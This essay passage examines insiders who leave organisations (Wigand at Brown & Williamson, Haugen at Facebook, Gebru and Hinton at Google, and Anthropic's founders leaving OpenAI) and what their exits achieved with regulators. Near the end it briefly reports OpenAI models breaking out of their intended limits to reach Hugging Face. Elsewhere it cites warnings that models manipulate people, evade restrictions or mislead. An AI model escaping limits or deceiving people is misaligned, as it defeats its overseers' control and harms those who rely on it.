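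Wigand's account was also not fully independent of the papers. He told Brenner that he had heard colleagues mention "Ariel" and "Hippo" but learned that these were BAT studies of health only when he read the documents Williams had taken. His account of those studies was therefore not separate confirmation of the documents.

Wigand sometimes overstated his case. According to a critical article by Legal Newsline, he testified in 1995 that Brown & Williamson put rat poison in pipe tobacco. The additive was coumarin, which is structurally similar to a compound in rat poison but is a different substance. Anyone with the toxicology report on coumarin could separate the real finding from the exaggeration.

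### How much did Wigand contribute to the 1998 settlement?

Mississippi had sued the tobacco companies in May 1994, eighteen months before Wigand's deposition. Tobacco companies usually defeated smokers' lawsuits by arguing that people knew the risks and chose to smoke. A state could reply that it had made no such choice but had still paid smokers' hospital bills. By early 1996 several states were using this argument.

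In June 1997 the tobacco companies agreed to a national settlement with about 40 states, and Brown & Williamson dropped its suit against Wigand as a condition of it, according to Kralev (2010), in *A Life Seriously Damaged by Smoking*. The deal required a new federal law, which Congress did not pass. In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement instead, under which the companies promised them about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on advertising. The other four states, including Mississippi and Minnesota, had settled separately.

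PBS's *Jeffrey Wigand* calls Wigand's evidence one of the most important turning points in the Mississippi case. Richard Scruggs, a lead lawyer for the state, told Brenner that none of it would have happened without Wigand and Williams. But Scruggs was also Wigand's personal lawyer, so he had reasons to praise him. In March 1996, weeks after the CBS broadcast, the small tobacco company Liggett became the first to settle with the states. The timing suggests that Wigand influenced the settlement, but Brenner attributes the idea of settling to Liggett's main shareholder, who wanted to take over a larger rival.

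Company documents kept putting pressure on the tobacco industry without Wigand's involvement. Minnesota's lawyers obtained millions of pages and used them to question the companies' scientists at trial. Thomas Bliley, a congressman who had long been one of the industry's firmest allies, subpoenaed company papers and put them on the internet. According to The Spokesman-Review, he believed Congress needed to see them before it acted on a settlement. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers. Her ruling compares their public denials with what they had recognised in internal documents.

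The states would probably have won a large settlement without Wigand, though perhaps later. A settlement without the lawsuits and the documents is much harder to imagine. His most distinctive contribution was helping overseers find and understand records. Former commissioner David Kessler explained in *Written Direct Testimony* (2004) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate nicotine as a drug only if the companies intended it to affect the body. FDA staff therefore had to gather evidence of intent, and Wigand secretly taught the agency's experts about ammonia and nicotine. Tobacco companies often answered document requests by delivering tons of paper, and Brenner suggests that Wigand's advice helped the FDA ask Brown & Williamson for specific documents.

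### How Haugen's documents reached overseers

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on political misinformation. She lost confidence in the company after it broke up her team following the 2020 US election. Before leaving in May 2021, she photographed her computer screen to copy thousands of pages of research, presentations and staff discussions.

With help from lawyers at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid, Haugen filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Facebook had misled investors. This gave her a protection that Wigand lacked, because SEC rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations. She also gave documents to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing its "Facebook Files" in September 2021 without naming her. Her lawyers sent Congress copies with some names removed,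 and a group of other news organisations later obtained them. She revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who led the subcommittee, had already asked Facebook in August 2021 for its studies of young people's mental health, but the company's reply did not include them.

Facebook answered Haugen's testimony by pointing out that she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had said repeatedly that she did not work on the research about teenagers. These points were relevant to her opinions about what executives intended, but they did not weaken the documents as evidence, because Facebook's own researchers had written them and Facebook accepted them as genuine.

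### What the Instagram studies measured

The best-known documents concerned Instagram, which Facebook owns. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". According to another, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

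Facebook published two of the slide decks with its own notes. It objected that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers, although other findings came from surveys of thousands. It also objected that the percentages often covered only those who already had a problem, and that the surveys measured how teenagers thought Instagram affected them, which cannot establish its actual effects.

The second objection makes a large difference to the headline figure. Suppose 100 girls answer a survey and 40 of them (an invented figure) have recently felt bad about their bodies. If 32 per cent of those 40 say Instagram made it worse, that is about 13 girls in 100. Facebook similarly said that about 1 per cent of all the teenagers surveyed reported suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. On a service with millions of teenage users, 1 per cent is still many people.

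Facebook was also right that self-reports could not establish causation. An unhappy girl may use Instagram more and blame it for feelings she would have had anyway, or she may not notice harm that it does cause. A better test would be to ask randomly chosen users to stop for a few weeks and compare them with users who carried on. But Facebook defended itself with the same kind of self-report it had criticised, saying that on 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

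Haugen's documents showed that Facebook's researchers had warned colleagues that Instagram might harm teenagers, while the company withheld the studies from senators who had asked for them. The documents did not prove that Instagram causes this harm. Facebook and its critics could both quote the slides, so outside scientists could judge the interpretations without deciding whether to trust Haugen.

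### What changed in the law

The main European bills were already under way when Haugen arrived. The British government had published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, after years of campaigning by bereaved parents and children's charities. That October, she gave evidence to the parliamentary committee examining the draft, and the bill became law two years later. Her evidence strengthened the case for making companies assess the risks of their designs, but it is hard to credit any major duty in the Act to her alone.

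The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, published in December 2020, already included yearly risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for approved researchers. Haugen spoke to the European Parliament in November 2021, two months before it voted on its version, and negotiators reached a deal in April 2022. Her testimony gave supporters of those rules a vivid example while Parliament was still settling its position.

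Her influence is easier to trace in the United States, although it led to less legislation there. Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, four months after hearing her testimony. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. A group of state attorneys general went further and opened an investigation into Instagram in November 2021, citing the reports about its internal research. In October 2023, more than 40 attorneys general sued the company, by then called Meta. As in the tobacco cases, the lawsuits let the states demand more documents than one person could have taken from the company.

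Facebook also paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, two weeks after the Journal's first reports. Attorneys general had been asking it to drop the plan since May, so the leak added to existing pressure.

### How companies responded to the risk of leaks

In October 2021 Facebook began restricting employees' access to some internal discussion groups about the safety of its services. This made it harder for anyone to leak documents as Haugen had, but also for employees to learn from one another's research.

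Stronger evidence of a change in Meta's research came in 2025, when current and former employees gave Congress documents about the company's virtual reality studies. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. According to The Washington Post, Meta's lawyers had responded to Haugen's disclosures by reviewing research on sensitive subjects such as children and harassment. They suggested that researchers describe findings less directly and involve lawyers so that attorney–client privilege would protect the results. Sattizahn said that a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality.

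Meta disputed this account, saying it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022 and that privacy law can require companies to delete data about young children. But the complaint was about what researchers could ask and write down, not how many studies Meta approved. In October 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers. Meta called these routine legal discussions and said nobody had destroyed any findings.

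Haugen cannot be the whole explanation, because court papers unsealed in November 2025 describe an earlier case. In a 2020 Facebook study, people who stopped using the service for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company ended the project. It says the method was flawed, while the school districts suing it say it suppressed the result.

The incentive to avoid written findings grew in March 2026, when juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in trials over harm to young users. Lawyers in both trials relied heavily on Meta's internal records. A company that studies a danger creates evidence that it knew about the danger, and so gives up the chance to plead ignorance.

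Tobacco lawyers understood this decades earlier. Brenner describes a Brown & Williamson lawyer's proposal to ship sensitive research abroad, tell staff that this was a way "to remove deadwood", and forbid them to take notes. In a memo quoted in Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers*, a tobacco company warned employees that a subpoena could reach even a draft in their desk or at home. Leaks can therefore lead companies to leave less evidence for overseers to find, unless the law requires them to do the research and keep the results.

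### Do former insiders crowd out earlier critics?

Maria Farrell had raised a different objection to former insiders in her 2020 essay for The Conversationalist, *The Prodigal Tech Bro*. She compared technology executives who turn against their old companies to the prodigal son of the Bible, who wastes his inheritance and comes home to a feast. She argued that newspapers, foundations and conference organisers welcome these executives as moral authorities, while activists who refused the companies' money and saw the problems years earlier struggle for attention. She also complained that the executives rarely admit they hurt anyone and prefer modest reforms to changes in who holds power. That September, in a follow-up titled *Story ate the world. I'm biting back*, she accused the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* of again putting such people at the centre and crowding out those who had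 suffered or wrecked their careers by speaking up.

Wigand doesn't fit her description well. He admitted on television that he "took the money" and did his job, and he ended up teaching high school for about $30,000 a year. The leak that supported him also brought more attention to Glantz, who had campaigned against the industry for years. Glantz's team interpreted the documents, and *60 Minutes* interviewed him alongside Wigand.

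Haugen fits Farrell's argument better. She had professional publicists and help from organisations funded by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, which few earlier critics of Facebook could have obtained. She told senators that she opposed breaking up the company and wanted a regulator to oversee it. Campaigners who thought Facebook was too powerful now had to argue with the most famous witness against it. Farrell had predicted this narrowing of the debate more than a year earlier.

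But Haugen's records also supported critics who had been right before her. Activists in Myanmar and Ethiopia had long complained that Facebook neglected dangerous posts in their languages. The documents showed how unevenly the company divided its safety work between countries, which outsiders could not have measured. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, had gone public in April 2021 with evidence that politicians were using fake accounts to manipulate the service. She testified to the same British committee a week before Haugen did, so Haugen's fame did not prevent the committee from hearing her.

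Nobody has measured whether earlier critics received fewer invitations or less money after Haugen appeared, so these examples don't show how common crowding out is. They do suggest that crowding out depends on what the former insider brings. A convert who offers opinions about technology competes for interviews and grants with activists who have held those opinions for years. Those activists can also use any records a former employee hands over, and may understand them better than the employee does.

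## Two departures from Google and two kinds of AI criticism: Timnit Gebru and Geoffrey Hinton

In May 2023, AI researchers applied Farrell's complaint about celebrated converts to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton had just left Google and was warning that AI might escape human control. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics research, had lost their jobs there more than two years earlier. They had warned about harm AI was already doing and about the companies that profit from it.

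### The paper on large language models

Gebru told the Ford Foundation (2023) that, as far as she knew, Google had hired her to do exactly what she did. In 2020 she was studying large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, asked whether these models were getting too big.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* objected partly to the money and energy that training consumes. It also argued that a huge collection of internet text over-represents the people who write most online. Women and girls made up less than 15 per cent of Wikipedia's contributors, and 67 per cent of Reddit's users were men, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). A model trained on such text can repeat its prejudices. When researchers tested GPT-2, an early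 model, it completed "the man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "the woman worked as" with "a prostitute". Deleting offensive words from the training text is a poor remedy, because it also removes words that minorities have reclaimed.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that a model strings words together by probability without understanding them, while readers assume that fluent text has a meaning behind it. It recommends weighing the costs before building a model, choosing and documenting its training text carefully, and looking for research directions that don't rely on larger models. Later models have made the title's comparison with parrots hard to defend, but the paper's points about cost and data do not depend on it.

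### Resigned or dismissed?

Gebru says the paper passed Google's normal approval process before managers told her to remove the names of all Google staff. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", according to MIT Technology Review (2020). He said it ignored too much relevant research, and that Gebru had shared it a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks.

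Gebru did not know who had criticised the paper. She offered to take her name off it if Google identified the reviewers and made later reviews more transparent, and said that otherwise she would negotiate a leaving date after her holiday. She also emailed a group of women colleagues, advising them to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference" and accusing the company of silencing marginalised voices. Google ended her employment the next day. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the message.

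Dean told staff that Gebru had offered to resign and that Google had accepted. Gebru wrote on Twitter that she "hadn't resigned" and had only asked for conditions (quoted in Information Age). She told Fortune (2020) that managers had cited her email to colleagues as grounds for ending her job immediately. The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Gebru raised the possibility of leaving, but Google decided that she would leave immediately, so "dismissed" is more accurate than "resigned". Unlike Shultz, who publicly threatened to leave Reagan's cabinet, Gebru made her threat privately, so Google could act on it before anyone outside took her side.

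By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had already signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, MIT Technology Review reported. The dispute also drew attention to the paper. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) reports that searches for "large language models" rose from zero to 100 within a week, apparently on a scale of relative interest.

Google promised an investigation but never released its results. Dean apologised in 2021 for how the company had handled Gebru's exit, and Google changed its procedures for research reviews, diversity and departures. But AI News (2021) reported that other AI specialists were leaving, and in February Google reorganised the ethics group and fired Mitchell. The company accused her of moving confidential files out of its systems, while Kahn (2021) reported concern that it was punishing her for supporting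 Gebru. Each of Hirschman's models fits part of this outcome, because the protest led to new procedures but the ethics group lost the two leaders most willing to object.

In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is funded by charitable foundations, including the Ford Foundation. She could now publish without a company's approval, but she could no longer see Google's unreleased work.

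### Hinton's departure

Hinton left Google in May 2023 after a decade there. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He told CNN (2023) that technology companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control.

Hinton's warning was a conversion message. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that he had recently changed his mind about the reasoning abilities of the systems he had spent his life researching. He now thought that machines much cleverer than people would learn to manipulate people and get around any restrictions. Within days, the White House and Elon Musk had asked him for advice, according to *'Godfather of A.I.' says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023).

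Hinton later called the usual story of his resignation "a myth". In Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, he explains that he left because he was 75 and could no longer program effectively, and that leaving happened to let him speak more freely. His exit was therefore weak evidence of conviction, since he was ready to retire anyway. People listened to him more because of his scientific reputation and his change of mind than because of any sacrifice. He also gave overseers little to investigate, since he did not accuse Google of anything, released no documents, and told CNN that he was no expert on regulation and had no solution.

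### What the two camps said about each other

CNN's Jake Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton answered that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving, and that the whistleblowers' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Gebru had voiced hers while she still worked at Google, so his first point sounded like a criticism of her timing.

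Mitchell said she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out when he held a powerful position at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it "a privilege" to skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about something further off. Gebru told Rolling Stone that Hinton was nowhere to be seen when Google fired her. He replied that he had never dealt with her at the company and had decided not to comment because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. This reasonably explains why he didn't take her side in an employment dispute, but not why he said nothing publicly about the risks she had studied.

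Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an AI ethics team at Twitter, went further and attacked the motives of people who worry about extinction. She told Rolling Stone that they were mostly wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, and so thought the world's biggest problem was whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. Her remark may help explain why different people worry about different risks, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim that AI could escape control.

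Hinton told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", but that being replaced by more intelligent machines was a more serious threat to humanity. He told PBS that many other people already talked about bias, and that he wanted to talk about a different risk. Gebru and her allies think this division of labour fails because attention, money and political effort are limited, and because stories about machines seizing power distract from the people and companies responsible for what AI does now. In *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'* (Pringle, 2023), Gebru compares AI to a gold rush in which the people making money are not the ones in the midst of it.

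Some of Gebru's allies also argued that talk of extinction served the companies' interests, though company leaders evidently disagreed about whether it did. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined Hinton in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, in which Hinton had invested, called such warnings harmful to practical policy.

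### A division older than Hinton's warning

The two camps were arguing well before Hinton left Google. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the worry about misdirected resources to a 2016 article in *Nature*. By August 2022, some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* were saying that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. That September, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) tried to reconcile the two concerns by arguing that present harms could make other global catastrophes more likely.

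In a November 2022 essay for *Wired*, Gebru criticised effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much research on AI catastrophe, for promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. In March 2023 she, Mitchell and their co-authors criticised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, because they thought it focused on imagined futures. Hinton did not sign the letter either, but his reason was that China would not stop training such systems.

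Hinton's departure gave one side of an existing dispute its most famous spokesman. It also added a personal grievance, because people could now compare how Google and the press had treated him and Gebru. The effect of Gebru's departure is harder to determine, since much of the open hostility came after it. Her dismissal made her better known and freed her to attack the industry, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would have intensified the dispute anyway. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise suggests that ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and fear of it, which is a simpler explanation than the fear causing the investment.

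Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written papers with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category. If the 1,233 authors who wrote only on safety and the 1,003 who wrote only on ethics had paired up at random, the figure would have been about half.

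Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected by five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random. A few well-connected people accounted for most of these connections. But 51 per cent of the authors in the network had published work matching keywords from both fields, so the communities are less separate than the 16.9 per cent figure suggests. Researchers may also work apart because they use different methods, not because they dislike one another. The data start in 2020, the year Gebru left, so they cannot show whether either departure widened the gap.

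### Does fear of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in three experiments during 2024. Participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

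The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
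|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, study 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them, study 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them, study 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood, study 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood, study 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact, study 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact, study 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

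Only the fall in perceived impact in the second study supports the distraction claim, and it disappeared in the larger third study. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and similarly found that concern rose when they described nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

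These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make ordinary readers care less about bias. Gebru's side has a stronger claim about institutions, which the experiments did not test. A legislator with one hour for a hearing, or a foundation with one grant to give, has to choose between concerns that a reader can hold at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this question as unresolved.

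Both kinds of AI criticism reached governments in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question of extinction reached the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. Among the critics concerned with present harms, Joy Buolamwini, who had studied racial bias in face recognition with Gebru, was invited by President Biden to a private meeting in the summer, where she raised the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit. In August the White House supported an event, run partly by Chowdhury's organisation, at which thousands of people tested chatbots for faults.

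### Cooperation and hostility since 2025

The two camps have worked together on some official documents. Hinton and Deborah Raji, a former collaborator of Gebru and Mitchell, both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. The report has sections on both bias and loss of control, so Roytburg and Miller are too harsh when they complain that it largely neglected bias and fairness. Hinton moved further from the companies in October 2025, when he signed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it.

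The hostility has also continued. Emily Bender, who was first author on the parrots paper, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, published *The AI Con* in 2025. They treat predictions of AI doom and promises of AI abundance as two forms of the same hype.

On 16 September 2026 Hinton briefed US senators from both parties at a private meeting called by Bernie Sanders, who unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence a week later (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The other speakers were Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned for caution, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. The organisers scheduled nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). No speaker came from Gebru's side of the dispute either, which is the kind of choice her allies had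 feared.

But the senators also had an actual incident to discuss, which Cotra had investigated. OpenAI's models had broken out of their intended limits and reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mitchell's description of loss of control as "farther off" was reasonable in 2023, but by the time of the briefing it had become partly a present harm. Hinton warned after the meeting that perhaps a year remained to set limits, according to Fourlis (2026) in the HuffPost Greece article *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*. By 29 September, talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce one before the election.

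## Leaving to build a rival: the founders of Anthropic

After losing her job at Google, Gebru founded an institute that studies AI from outside the industry. Hinton retired. The researchers who left OpenAI at the end of 2020 instead started Anthropic, which trains the same kind of models as OpenAI. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering on record.

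Unlike Hirschman's dissatisfied customers, who switch to an existing rival, Anthropic's founders built a new one. They hoped its example would change how other companies behaved, so they wanted their exit to work as a kind of voice as well.

### Polite reasons, then blunter ones

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He had helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and a few colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked him and said he looked forward to collaborating. Amodei told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence. Bromley would call this a defector's exit because both sides agreed on an account of it, although that account blamed nobody.

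The announcement also gave outsiders very little information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined OpenAI and then resigned, shared it in an online post, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, and asked whether anyone knew what the new project was.

Altman said OpenAI's focus on safety research had "never been stronger". He put research and products under one executive, Mira Murati, who argued that selling products gave OpenAI experience in deploying models safely. Amodei's group wanted to do less product work, so the two sides may already have disagreed about this.

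The founders gave a fuller explanation in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, said that seven people had left OpenAI together to make a "focused research bet" on safety in large models. Neither accused OpenAI of anything; Dario said they had been making the same bet inside a larger organisation and wanted one that made every strategic decision with that bet in mind.

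Amodei became blunter as the companies became competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that he had quit to build a more trusted model. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with people "when you don't have the same vision" and don't trust them (Business Today, 2026). A Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima reports that the founders also left because of struggles over power and credit.

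Amodei now has a commercial reason to describe OpenAI as untrustworthy, so his later statements are weaker evidence about 2020 than a memo from the time would be. But the founders' interest in safety predated their departure. Some of them had worked on the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### The argument for a safety-minded competitor

The founders' argument began with research on how language models change as they grow. The models get steadily better at predicting the next word, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Dario Amodei gave the example of adding two three-digit numbers. A model with five billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, always got the answer wrong, while one with a hundred billion was right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Researchers who study only small models would miss such jumps, some of which could be dangerous. Daniela Amodei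 said that larger models had in effect learned to mislead people, though without intending to. Training large models cost more than most universities could afford, so people who wanted to study them generally needed a company that built them.

Amodei also argues that a careful company can change its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "race to the top". He described one way this works in an essay of 30 November 2026, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This remedies the weakness Hirschman saw in silent exit, because managers learn why they are losing people. However, Mowshowitz worries that candidates may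 praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

A third benefit is authority with governments. Legislators need to know which rules a frontier lab can follow, and when a lab supports a rule, its competitors have a harder time claiming that the rule is impossible to follow. A university researcher who supports the same rule cannot show that a business could survive under it.

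In 2022 Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei said the company should work on models reasonably close to the best, but should not race ahead or build models much bigger than anyone else's. By October 2026 he was arguing that the race to the top works far better when the company leading it is at the frontier.

### The argument against another racer

Resigning adds some risk of catastrophe, *r*, and speaking out removes some, *s*. A founder also adds some risk, *q*, by giving other labs a reason to hurry, and removes some, *n*, through the new company's research, example and influence on laws. Founding the company makes the world safer only if

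*s* + *n* > *r* + *q*

Anthropic's founders left without criticising OpenAI in public, so *s* was close to zero and their case depended almost entirely on *n*.

Amodei replies that *q* is small because others would build powerful AI anyway. In the 2022 interview he listed large models from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, and mentioned others in China, South Korea and Israel. One more developer adds little pressure when there are already many, but a leading developer adds more. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

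Events in 2022 offer some support to each side. Anthropic says it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, that summer and held it back to avoid starting a race. The race started anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic then joined it.

The money is harder to explain away. A company that wants to study the strongest models has to pay for them, so it needs investors and customers. By 2023 Anthropic had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. In October 2026 Fortune estimated that the seven co-founders' combined stake was worth about $200 billion. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but each would still have shares worth billions of dollars.

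Anthropic's founders have more reason than Hirschman's officials to deceive themselves about the good they do, because they have far more to lose. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei has admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits. This is a good reason to want someone without shares in the company to check his judgement, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about the risks.

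### Did rivals copy the scaling policy?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It required Anthropic to have certain protections ready before training or releasing a model that could do certain kinds of serious harm, and to pause if it did not.

OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's theory, but the companies may have had reasons other than imitating Anthropic. The evaluation group now called METR had developed the idea of such policies, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. At another summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. Anthropic probably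 led rivals to publish sooner by showing that a company could accept written limits and still attract investors, but it is much less clear that they would have published nothing without it.

Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Ten months later Anthropic dropped its own promise that it would pause regardless of what others did.

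### Where worried researchers went

Anthropic also raised *A* in Hirschman's inequality, the value of the best alternative elsewhere, for safety researchers who had stayed at OpenAI. They could now move to a lab with similar computing power and more colleagues who shared their worries. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned and joined Anthropic in May 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved that August, saying he wanted to concentrate on making AI systems do what people intend, but he left Anthropic about six months later.

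The 1970 model predicts that such moves leave OpenAI with fewer and weaker objections, but nobody has counted them. OpenAI kept losing senior safety staff. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* describes a 2026 plan for Johannes Heidecke to leave and for one executive to oversee both research and safety. Altman had combined similar responsibilities when Amodei left in 2020. This arrangement can bring safety staff into decisions earlier, but they also answer to someone with other goals.

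Yet people at OpenAI kept speaking out. In 2026 staff at several labs signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists among the signers Saachi Jain, whom OpenAI had chosen as Heidecke's interim successor, and Joshua Achiam, its former head of mission alignment. Amodei and several of his co-founders also signed. This looks more like Hirschman's 1993 revision, in which people who leave and people who stay end up pushing in the same direction.

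Worried employees at Anthropic have fewer places to go. If they already work at the lab they consider most careful, leaving usually means giving up frontier research, so Hirschman's model predicts that they will argue for longer before they resign. Some have resigned anyway, including Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research and left in February 2026. Outsiders mostly can't see how much the others argue or whether managers listen.

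### Anthropic's record on legislation

Anthropic has helped pass safety laws and has also asked legislators to weaken them. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic asked for changes, including weaker powers to enforce it before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted several of its requests, and Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

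The following year Amodei publicly fought a proposal in Congress to stop states regulating AI. Anthropic also backed California's SB 53, which requires large developers, including its competitors, to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic had already done voluntarily. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version and played a key role in passing the law when AI regulation was unpopular. If Anthropic did play that role, the law is the best evidence for the founders' claim that a frontier company can speak to governments with authority.

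In October 2026 a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates used the phrase "viscerally angry" and said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They objected that it would override important state laws and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than an existing proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

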